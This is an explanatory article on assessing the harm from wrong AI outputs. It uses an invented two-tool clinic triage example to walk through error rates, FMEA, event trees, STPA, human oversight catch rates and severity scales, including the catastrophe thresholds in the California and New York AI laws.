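# Assessing the worst-case consequences of wrong AI decisions: methods, assessors and deployment

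## Why an error rate does not show how much harm an AI system can do

A consequence assessment of an AI system examines who could be harmed by the system's mistakes, how badly and how often. Military engineers, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors did this kind of work under other names long before the current generation of AI. The assessment starts from a wrong output, which is an answer, score, classification or action that is incorrect or unsuitable. An output can also be wrong because it leaves something out. If a system recommends only rest when it should have recommended a blood test, the output is wrong even if the advice to rest is sound.

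Most of the dangerous errors in AI medical advice seem to be omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on 100 cases built from real requests from generalist doctors for specialist advice. It compared the systems' advice with physicians' ratings of the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions. The best model's advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases and the worst model's in 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when a model had only implied it.

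An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. It is easy to measure and compare, but it gives every error the same weight.

### Two tools for sorting patients' messages

In an invented example, a network of clinics receives 100,000 patient messages a year, of which 1,000 are urgent and 99,000 are routine. The network is choosing between two AI tools that flag urgent messages so that a nurse reads them first. The task itself is real, and *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, a 2026 benchmark, has language models rank messages from patient portals by urgency. The models have to go by medical content and ignore tone, since a frightened message may describe nothing urgent.

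| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed (of 1,000) | 50 | 10 |
| Routine messages wrongly flagged (of 99,000) | 1,980 | 4,950 |
| All errors | 2,030 | 4,960 |
| Error rate | 2.03% | 4.96% |

A makes fewer than half as many errors as B. But a program that marks every message as routine would make only 1,000 errors, an error rate of 1%, which is about half of A's. Nobody would install that program, because it would miss every urgent message.

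The error count is misleading because only one message in a hundred is urgent. False flags account for about 98% of A's errors and nearly all of B's, so the overall rate mostly measures how a tool treats routine messages. A test with a different mix of cases would give a different rate for the same tool. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* compares six models and reports 89.11% accuracy on written cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care. The models did well on the emergencies and more often confused routine visits with home observation, so their accuracy would probably drop on messages like the clinic network's.

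B misses 40 fewer urgent messages than A but raises 2,970 more false alarms. A missed message could come from a patient with chest pain who then waits three days for a reply. A false alarm might only mean that a nurse opens a prescription request earlier than necessary, though nearly 5,000 of them a year take time away from other patients. The table does not justify choosing either system, even if missing an emergency seems obviously worse, because it does not show how much harm each kind of error does.

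### The same problem in tests of real systems

ChatGPT Health is a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how it judged the urgency of 60 written patient cases, each in 16 variants. Where the case had a single correct answer, the service overestimated the urgency of 83 of 128 non-urgent presentations and underestimated the urgency of 33 of 64 emergencies. The false alarms outnumber the missed emergencies by more than two to one, but in none of them did the service advise going to an emergency department. In most, it recommended a doctor's appointment that the patient did not need. In the 33 missed emergencies, it advised patients with worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24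 to 48 hours.

All the emergency cases were versions of two scenarios, and one of them, the asthma attack, accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary run on textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service missed none in 128 responses. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a 2026 reply to the study, also objects that the researchers made the service choose a single letter and barred it from asking clarifying questions. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in ordinary conversation. But the difference in seriousness between the two kinds of error does not depend on that figure.

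An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate among high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, graded 150 answers from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4.7% of all cases as less urgent than they were, but 8% of the high-risk ones. The figures for Grok 4.1 were 13.3% and 22%. The high-risk samples were small, with 50 answers per model, so ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents only four answers. Still, all three models did worse on the high-risk cases.

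A high error rate can also occur with little visible harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found tools that rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were, but no study in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. In the study with the highest rate (151 of 877 cases), the researchers reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found no patient whose safety the tool had compromised. This is somewhat reassuring, but a sample of that size could easily miss a death that occurs once in several thousand cases.

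### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish harm from the hazards that can lead to it. Harm is injury or loss to people, their rights, property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) gives the example of fuel, which is a hazard only when it is in the wrong place. In the clinic network, the wrong output is the label "routine" on an urgent message. The hazard is the urgent message lying unread in the routine queue, and the harm is any injury the patient suffers because of the delay. If a nurse clears the routine queue that afternoon, the hazard ends before it harms the patient.

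Likelihood is how often, or with what probability, a harm is expected in a stated period or number of uses. Tool A's 50 missed messages a year are not a likelihood of harm, because they count wrong outputs and some of those patients will be fine. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, however rare it is. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a later edition of the same standard, defines risk as the combination of the two. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add an older formulation by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, in which a risk has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. On this view, a benchmark score is an early input to a risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at what a model can do and give no figure for harm.

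Safety also involves more than avoiding wrong outputs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that a system can meet its specification and still hurt someone. A self-driving car that moves into the correct lane for its turn has done what its designers asked, but it may have forced another driver to brake hard on the way. The designers need a separate safety requirement that forbids this.

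These quantities all depend on both the model and its context of use, meaning the particular decision, users and setting that an assessment covers. Khlaaf borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving for a description of the conditions under which a system should behave properly. Without one, she argues, a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank supervisors issued in April 2026, similarly states that similar models can present different risks at two banks, and that an accurate model can carry high risk if people misapply it. Tool A presents a greater risk in a clinic where the routine queue takes three days than in one where nurses read every message by evening.

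The context also includes what would happen without the system. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model they tested. The clinic network would have to compare A and B with its current arrangement, in which patients may already be waiting too long.

### Before the accident

An accuracy test compares a system's outputs with correct answers and produces counts like those in the table. An accident investigation starts with a harm that has happened and traces its causes. A consequence assessment starts with errors that a system makes or might make and works out what harm they could do. It is useful mainly because it can be done before the harm happens. Under the 2012 military standard, the appropriate authority must accept the known risks before anyone is exposed to them. Investigations still contribute,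 because the Department of Defense expects reports of later mishaps to raise or lower the earlier risk estimate, and someone must then accept the revised risk.

Working forward has a price, which is that the assessor has to estimate events nobody has seen. The nuclear industry ran into this early.

### Where the practice came from

The military standard goes back to July 1969. By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had also developed fault trees, diagrams that combine individual equipment failures into the probability of a larger accident. A US government team used them for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regards as the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, one that estimates both the probability of an accident and its consequences. In the NRC's history of the study, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, agency historian Thomas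 Wellock writes that the team had little data on core meltdowns, which had never happened, and presented very low probabilities with more confidence than the data allowed. An outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible, and the Commission disowned the executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, in 1979. It involved both small coolant leaks and operator error, which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study was useful for understanding how an accident could unfold, but its estimates of how often one would happen were much less trustworthy, which is a reason for caution when an AI assessment offers a precise probability.

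Banking brought the practice closer to AI, because the failures it dealt with were in calculations. US bank supervisors published guidance on validating models in 2000. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) then defined model risk by the bad consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs, so the definition focuses on the decision rather than the model's accuracy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it.

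Governments adopted a different model for automated decisions, the algorithmic impact assessment, which is a written analysis of whom a system may affect and how. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes these assessments as copies of impact assessments from other domains. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in effect since April 2019, makes one mandatory for Canadian federal departments. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that includes questions about how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. *Assembling Accountability* (Data & Society, 2023) examines older kinds of impact assessment, including environmental, human rights and privacy assessments, and warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical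 metrics.

That warning also applies to the clinic network, which has to find out how bad a missed message or a needless flag can be before it chooses between A and B. The managers who want a tool running by spring may not be the right people to judge this. The network then has to use the judgement to decide whether to buy A or B, use either one only while a nurse reads the rest of the queue, or buy neither.

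## How a wrong output turns into harm

Tool A's 50 missed messages a year lead to serious harm only if no nurse catches them in time and the illness gets worse. To find out how much harm they do, an assessor has to follow them through these steps. Safety engineers have several methods for this, but a simpler scheme from drug regulation is a good place to start because it shows how much the harm depends on what surrounds the tool.

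### Model influence and decision consequence

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It combines two factors into "model risk". Model influence is how much the AI output counts in a decision compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the result is if the decision is wrong. The assessor rates the two separately, and model risk rises with either. The FDA adapted these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

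The draft explains the ratings with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The decision would be based on the model's output alone, so the model's influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly rated low-risk could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment.

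Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses, and an AI system checks images of every vial for the correct volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before releasing the batch. This lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
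|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: deciding who goes home | High | High | High |
| Drug B: checking the volume of vials | Low | High | Medium |
| Tool A, routine queue waits three days | High | High | High |
| Tool A, nurses read every message by evening | Low | High | Medium |

The last two rows apply the scheme to the clinic network, which is outside the scope of the guidance.

According to a footnote in the draft, companies should rate the decision consequence without regard to how they use the model, and should consider both how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is. Decision consequence is therefore broader than severity, which doesn't include probability.

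The low influence rating in the last row also needs some care, because a reported check may supply little separate evidence. In the Drug B example, the sample measurement is separate evidence because it would show a wrong volume whatever the AI system had concluded. A nurse who reads the whole message also supplies separate evidence, but one who sees the label "routine" and skims the text supplies very little, even though the network could truthfully report that a nurse checks every message.

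The rating determines how much a company has to prove. The FDA may ask for minimal information about some low-risk models. For high-risk models, it may want full details of the model and its data, and it expects stricter performance criteria. If the evidence for a model is too weak, one remedy is to reduce the model's influence, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025). For the clinic network, that could mean having a nurse read the rest of the queue.

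The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also still lists it as a draft, next to principles that the agency agreed with the European Medicines Agency in January 2026. Staff departures may slow it further. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority. A final version would still be a recommendation that companies would not have to follow.

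### Failure mode and effects analysis

The two FDA ratings show that a use is risky but not how the harm would come about. To find out how, assessors can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through a process one step at a time and identify how each step could fail. FMEA is common in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

The first step is to form a team that knows the work. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* describes one such team for a hospital in Hangzhou, China. Its nine members included doctors, infection specialists, laboratory staff, senior nurses and software engineers, each with at least five years' experience and direct involvement in the process under review. The team then maps the process and lists how each step can fail and what each failure would cause.

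Next, the members score every failure, typically from 1 to 10, on how severe its effect is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number". This is common practice, although multiplying rank scores is mathematically flawed. *Application of failure mode and effect analysis* (Li, He and Wang, 2017) describes how 15 hospital staff used the method on bloodstream infections from catheters. The staff identified 25 failure modes and took immediate action on those with a priority number of 100 or more. After the changes, they recalculated the numbers and compared them with the old ones.

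For the message tool, part of the table might look like this, with invented scores:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool labels an urgent message "routine" | Patient waits up to three days | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Tool flags a routine message | Nurse loses a few minutes | 3 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Nurse dismisses a correct flag | Urgent message goes back to the routine queue | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
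| Patient does not see the clinic's reply | Patient does not act on the advice | 8 | 2 | 8 | 128 |

No accuracy test would have revealed two of the three failures that score above 100, because they are not errors by the tool. The failure in the third row also matters for the choice between the tools. Tool A raises 2,930 flags a year, of which 950 (about one in three) are correct. Tool B raises 5,940, of which 990 (one in six) are correct. Nurses who find that five out of six flags are false may start to dismiss flags too quickly, so the team might give this failure a higher occurrence score for Tool B.

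The table can only contain failures that somebody on the team thought of. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) examined whether an FMEA gives a true picture of the process. Two teams from several professions at a British hospital each analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the teams' maps of the process with what they observed on the wards, showed the findings to other health professionals and compared them with the hospital's incident reports.

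The clinic network could run the same checks cheaply. It could have someone watch the nurses at work for a few days, since people often describe the official procedure rather than what they do. It could also ask a second group of staff to list possible failures before seeing the first group's list. Any serious failure that appears on only one list would be a warning that both are incomplete.

An FMEA also treats each failure separately. It lists a wrong label and an overworked nurse in different rows, but the patient in the example is harmed when both affect the same message.

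### An event tree for Tool A

An event tree follows such combinations. It begins with one unwanted event and branches at each later point where things could go well or badly. Each branch has a probability, and multiplying along a path gives the probability of its outcome. Suppose that nurses catch 80% of the urgent messages Tool A has labelled "routine", and that 10% of the uncaught ones lead to serious harm. The tree then works out as follows for one year:

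1. Tool A labels 50 urgent messages "routine".
2. Nurses catch 40 of them in time, and 10 remain.
3. Of those 10 patients, 9 avoid serious harm and 1 does not.

If the tool produces 50 wrong messages a year, nurses catch 80% of them, and 10% of the rest cause serious harm, the result is 50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1 serious harm a year. If nurses catch only 40%, 30 wrong messages remain and the result is 50 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 3, even though the tool makes the same errors.

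| Share of missed messages that nurses catch | Serious harms a year, Tool A | Serious harms a year, Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 3 | 0.6 |
| None | 5 | 1 |

On these figures, Tool B with nobody reading the routine queue would cause as much serious harm as Tool A with nurses who catch four out of five missed messages. A manager who compared only the two tools, or only the two staffing plans, would not see this.

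The estimate of one serious harm a year is an average. Even if it is right, the chance of a year with none is about 37%, assuming the harms occur independently. If the average were three, the chance would still be about 5%. So the network could not conclude from a first year without serious harm that Tool A is safe.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability applies to the messages that reach that branch. The 10% chance of serious harm might be accurate for all missed messages, but nurses will more easily catch the obvious ones, such as crushing chest pain. The 10 that remain may be the vaguest, perhaps from patients with early sepsis who write only that they feel strange. If 30% of those patients come to serious harm, that is three a year, even though the nurses catch 80% of the missed messages.

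The tree also starts from only one kind of wrong output. False alarms need their own tree, and counting them could reduce Tool B's advantage. At an 80% catch rate, B causes 0.8 fewer serious harms a year than A. If nobody looks at a message again in time after its correct flag is dismissed, and 10% of those patients come to serious harm, eight more such dismissals a year would cancel the difference. That is less than 1% of B's 990 correct flags.

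### How often people catch the mistakes

The estimate for Tool A triples when the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, so the network needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, consider it unsafe to assume, as many organisations do, that a person in the process will notice errors. They write that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective because they misread the interface, lose track of what mode the system is in, or come to depend on the automation. Supervisors also tire of alarms and of watching for rare events, and their skills decline without practice. Kroll and Berzins think these problems are manageable if the designers understand how they arise in the particular system.

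Most of these reasons apply to the clinic nurses. With Tool A, 97,070 messages a year go to the routine queue and 50 of them are urgent, or about one in 1,900. A nurse who reads 100 routine messages a day would see an urgent one roughly every 19 working days. It's hard to stay alert for something that rare, and harder when a tool that is usually right has already labelled the message routine.

The kind of error also matters, because human review may catch false alarms but not misses. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend that a doctor review the findings of an AI system that screens retinal images for diabetic eye disease, to avoid false positives. But if doctors review only the cases the system flags, they will never see the patients it missed. Similarly, if nurses using the message tool concentrate on flagged messages, they will correct many of the 1,980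 false alarms and none of the 50 misses. Wu and colleagues found that most severe errors in AI medical advice were omissions, so this kind of check could miss the most serious errors.

Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. A person should take part in high- and medium-risk decisions, while for low risks it is enough to monitor the system and step in when needed. As an example of monitoring, they describe a model that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and passes on the cases it cannot handle. This works for cases the model flags as difficult. Tool A gives no such signal when it mislabels a message, so monitoring alone would probably miss the error.

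They also quote a more sceptical argument by Green, who wrote in 2022 that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies expect of them. In his view, such policies make faulty government algorithms look legitimate, and oversight should come mainly from institutions instead. Khlaaf lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" may have, from adding resilience to being a mere "warm body", and argues that a vague description of the role hides the risks that come with it. The description "A nurse reviews the queue", for example, leaves out how long the nurse has for each message, whether the label is visible and what happens when two nurses are ill.

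These are reasons to doubt that the catch rate is high, but they do not show what the rate is. A figure from another hospital would be of limited use because the rate depends on workload and on how the software displays the label. The network could measure its own rate by placing invented urgent messages in the routine queue and counting how many the nurses catch in time. The nurses should know that these tests take place but not when, because they would read more carefully than usual if they expected one.

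Such a test has to be fairly large. If nurses caught 40 out of 50 test messages, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 67% to 89%. In the event tree, that range gives roughly 0.6 to 1.7 serious harms a year for Tool A. This result would rule out a catch rate of 40%, but only for messages like the invented ones.

### System-theoretic process analysis

The assessor enters the catch rate into the event tree as a fixed number, but in reality the tool can change it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed to find such effects. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended. The analysis has four steps.

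In the first step, the analysts define the losses, here a patient's injury or death, and the hazards, here an urgent message left unread for too long. They then derive a requirement from these, for instance that a nurse must read every urgent message within two hours.

The second step is to draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the process and what information comes back. In the clinic network, managers set the number of nurses and the tool's threshold for flagging. The tool sets the order in which nurses see the messages, and the nurses decide what the patient should do. Information comes back when nurses correct a label, staff report an incident or a patient writes again. Gaps in the diagram often reveal problems. For example, if the software has no button for correcting a label, neither the managers nor the vendor will find out how many messages the tool misses.

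In the third step, the analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to the hazard. STPA distinguishes four ways, and for the action "flag a message" they could be:

| Way the action can be unsafe | Example in the clinic network |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when needed | An urgent message gets no flag |
| The controller takes it when it does harm | So many routine messages get flags that nurses reach the urgent ones late |
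| The timing or order is wrong | The tool runs overnight and flags a morning message the next day |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The flag disappears once a nurse opens the message, before anyone has replied |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. In one scenario for the network, Tool A performs as the vendor promised and nobody reports an incident for six months, so the managers move nurses from the routine queue to other work. The remaining nurses skim, and their catch rate drops from 80% to 40%. The expected number of serious harms rises from one a year to three, although the tool's accuracy has not changed and nobody has broken a rule.

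An FMEA team could have thought of this, but nothing in its table would have led them to it, because no single step fails. It is easier to see in the diagram, which includes the managers and the information they act on. The diagram also suggests a remedy, which is to show the managers the catch rate alongside the tool's accuracy before they move any staff.

STPA can show that a staffing cut could cause harm, but it does not produce probabilities, so the network still needs the event tree to estimate how much harm. STPA also takes a lot of work, because even this small diagram contains several control actions, and each needs its own table.

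### Whether methods made for hardware suit AI

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems. Engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts fail at random. A company can test thousands of identical components and use the average time until one fails to calculate how often the whole machine will break down. Software, which does not wear out, fails systematically. A design fault causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return, and only a change to the design removes it.

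In her view, machine learning makes this worse because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore cannot infer the model's behaviour from its design, and many of the usual techniques for checking software, such as formal verification, do not apply. She adds that FMEA covers defects in components and so leaves out failures that emerge from interactions between them.

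Running a second copy of a model helps with random failures but does little about systematic ones. Suppose the clinic network runs two copies of Tool A and flags a message if either copy does. Each copy misses 5% of urgent messages. If the copies failed at random, both would miss only 0.25%, or 2.5 messages a year instead of 50. But two copies of the same model will tend to miss the same messages, so the number would stay close to 50. An assessor who assumed that the copies fail at random, as hardware does, would underestimate the harm by a factor of about 20.

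The objection also applies to the event tree. Tool A's 5% miss rate is an average over the messages in a particular test. If the tool regularly misses heart attacks that patients describe as indigestion, the rate will rise when the network opens a clinic whose patients more often describe them that way. The 50 at the start of the tree is therefore reliable only to the extent that the test messages resemble the real ones.

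Khlaaf's criticism is weaker against the kind of FMEA that hospitals carry out. A hospital team can list a nurse dismissing a flag as a possible failure without treating the nurse as a component that fails at random at a measured rate. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for component defects within a broader assessment, which she recommends building on the US military's 2012 system safety standard. She also considers techniques such as STPA necessary for analysing interactions. But the military standard rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, and Khlaaf regards the likelihood of failures in AI systems as an open problem.

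Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept much of the same criticism but still want to estimate likelihood. They start from the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment, but agree that a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and that fault trees and average times between failures are not enough. A network's behaviour may also change with each release. They still trace a chain of events from a cause to a harm, but change three parts of the method.

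First, the assessor starts from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its domain knowledge and what it can act on, rather than from a list of broken components. For the clinic network, this would draw attention to a tool that can also draft replies. A reassuring reply to a patient with sepsis could do more harm than a wrong label, and a count of wrong labels would not include it.

Second, the assessor traces the paths between these aspects and harm in both directions. To work backwards from a death, the network would ask what must have happened for nobody to read the patient's message in time. Under the framework, the assessor also traces how harms spread into society, which matters more for a general-purpose model with millions of users than for a tool in a few clinics.

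Third, the assessor breaks uncertain scenarios into smaller parts, records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and places likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues consider this necessary when there is little or no past data. It should help assessors avoid the overconfidence of the Reactor Safety Study, but the recorded assumptions can still be wrong, and the true value can fall outside even a wide band.

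Neither Khlaaf nor Wisakanto and colleagues believe that an assessor could calculate a precise rate of AI failures from the system's parts, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Khlaaf doubts that assessors yet know how to determine a likelihood, while Wisakanto and colleagues think a rough, well-documented estimate is better than none. Khlaaf's doubt is a serious objection for a general-purpose model that might cause a catastrophe nobody has seen. The clinic network can estimate likelihood more easily because it can count missed messages and measure how many the nurses catch.

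Rough bands would even help the network choose. At either catch rate, 80% or 40%, Tool A falls in the band from 1 to 10 serious harms a year and Tool B in the band from 0.1 to 1. But at 80%, Tool A is at the lower edge of its band. If nurses caught 85% of its missed messages instead, the estimate would drop to 0.75 and Tool A would move into the same band as Tool B, although hardly anything would have changed for patients. The network should therefore keep the calculation next to the band, so that decision-makers can see how close the estimate is to the edge.

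## How severity is defined and how reliably people rate it

The estimate of one serious harm a year for Tool A depends on what the clinic network counts as serious. The event tree assumed that 10% of the urgent messages nobody catches in time lead to serious harm. A doctor who counts every unplanned hospital admission might put that share at 20%, and one who counts only death and permanent disability might put it at 5%. If nurses catch 80% of the missed messages, the first doctor would expect two serious harms a year and the second would expect one every two years, even if they agree on what happens to every patient.

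Tool B would cause a fifth as many serious harms as Tool A under either definition, so the network could compare the two tools' missed messages without choosing between the definitions. It would need to choose one to weigh missed messages against false alarms, or to decide whether either tool is safe enough to use.

### Gravity, reach and reversibility

A widely used definition comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the official commentary, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, companies judge the severity of a human rights impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is for each person, and scope is how many people it reaches. Irremediable character concerns whether anyone can restore those people to a situation at least as good as their situation before the harm.

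An impact can be severe on one of these grounds alone. If a wrong label causes a clinic to miss a heart attack, one patient is affected, but the damage to the heart muscle is permanent. Tool A's 1,980 false alarms involve far more people, but most of them take up a few minutes of a nurse's time. Severity does not depend on the size of the organisation. The commentary allows small companies simpler procedures, but those with severe impacts must take corresponding measures.

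Reversibility can also help sort whole fields of use. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) grouped nine applications of language models into three tiers to test the models for bias. They put medical decisions, legal judgment, recruitment and mental health in the severe tier because biased outputs in these fields can do irreversible damage. Education and translation are in the moderate tier, where they expect slower and more reversible harm. General-purpose chatbots are in the mild tier, partly because users typically have other sources of information. They concede that the sorting is subjective and that medical translation, for example, would belong in the severe tier. A general-purpose chatbot would also belong there when someone asks it whether chest pain needs urgent care, so a rater should judge the use rather than the type of software.

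### Fixed categories

A severity score from 1 to 10, as in the failure table for the message tool, means little unless the raters know what each number stands for. The US military's 2012 system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, instead has four categories, each defined by the results that belong in it. Khlaaf offers a version for general-purpose AI models.

| Category | MIL-STD-882E | Khlaaf's version |
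|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", irreversible and significant environmental damage, or significant loss of systems or assets |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability, injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, significant but reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may harm people mentally or physically; consequential error for many people; significant but reversible environmental damage; considerable loss of assets |
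| 3, marginal (Khlaaf: major) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day, moderate and reversible environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Injury or consequential error for a few people, reversible environmental damage, or moderate loss of assets |
| 4, negligible (Khlaaf: minor) | Injury or illness without a lost working day, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000 | Injury or consequential error without long-term harm, minimal environmental damage, or negligible loss of assets |

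Two raters who know how many people an accident sent to hospital and how much it cost should usually choose the same severity category under the military standard. But the standard is for weapons, vehicles and other equipment, and it doesn't cover discrimination or manipulation unless they lead to injury or financial loss.

Khlaaf's table covers these harms, and its "consequential error" would include a wrong diagnosis or a wrongly refused loan. But raters have to decide for themselves how many people are "many" and what makes an error consequential. The top category also includes "direct harm" with no stated minimum severity, so on a literal reading a sprained wrist would be rated as severe as a death.

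One example in Khlaaf's risk assessment template is a classifier that overlooks skin cancer on non-white skin. The template gives this hazard a severity of 2, or critical, but a missed melanoma can be fatal, and the severity table puts death in category 1. A rater could defend either number, depending on whether the rating should reflect a typical outcome or the worst one.

Neither scale has a level above a single death. That is enough for the clinic network, where harms occur one patient at a time, but a developer whose model might contribute to a thousand deaths needs a scale with higher levels.

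### When a harm becomes a catastrophe

Two US state laws that impose duties on developers of the most capable AI models set a higher threshold. California's law (ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the damage must be to property and the harm must arise from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

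New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds as California's law, according to the amending bill from the New York State Senate. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that the earlier bill set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as part of a broader alignment with California's law. An incident that seriously injured 60 people would meet the new threshold but not the old one.

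The definition counts a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 serious injuries would meet it, but 50 deaths would not unless property damage exceeded $1 billion. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that builds up gradually. If 60 clinic networks used Tool A and one person a year was seriously harmed at each, those harms would not meet the definition because they would be separate incidents. The laws have a narrower purpose than a general assessment of severity, so a harm outside their definition can still be very bad.

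Expert surveys may use an even higher threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about AI risks and counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The word "catastrophic" therefore covers very different events, and the thresholds also imply different ways of weighing harm to people against financial loss.

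| Definition | People | Money | Dollars per person at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | 1 death or permanent total disability | $10 million | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | About $20 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | About $100,000 |

Each scale puts the two amounts in the same category, so a rater has to treat them as equally severe, although probably nobody intended the last column as the price of a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds at each level of their scale may not be equivalent. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime, which their scale also counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

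### A harmful omission

The military categories depend on the result, so they are no basis for rating an omission as less severe than an action that injures a healthy person. If Tool A labels a heart attack "routine" and the patient dies but would have lived with prompt treatment, the severity is catastrophic, even though the tool did not cause the heart attack. Khlaaf's phrase "direct harm" is less helpful here, since a rater could take it to exclude harm from an untreated illness.

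The severity of an omission is the difference between what happens to the patient and what would have happened after a correct output. If a patient with untreatable cancer waits three days for a reply, the harm includes three days of avoidable pain but not the death a few months later. Omissions are harder to rate than wrong actions because the rater has to know what treatment could have achieved. They are also easy to overlook in records, where the harm from a message that nobody answered in time may look like an illness that got worse on its own.

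### A thousand refused claims and one death

Suppose one AI system wrongly refuses 1,000 applications for benefits and another makes a mistake that kills one person. Under the Guiding Principles, the death is graver and cannot be undone, while the refusals affect more people. The principles contain no formula for combining these three components, so they don't determine which is worse.

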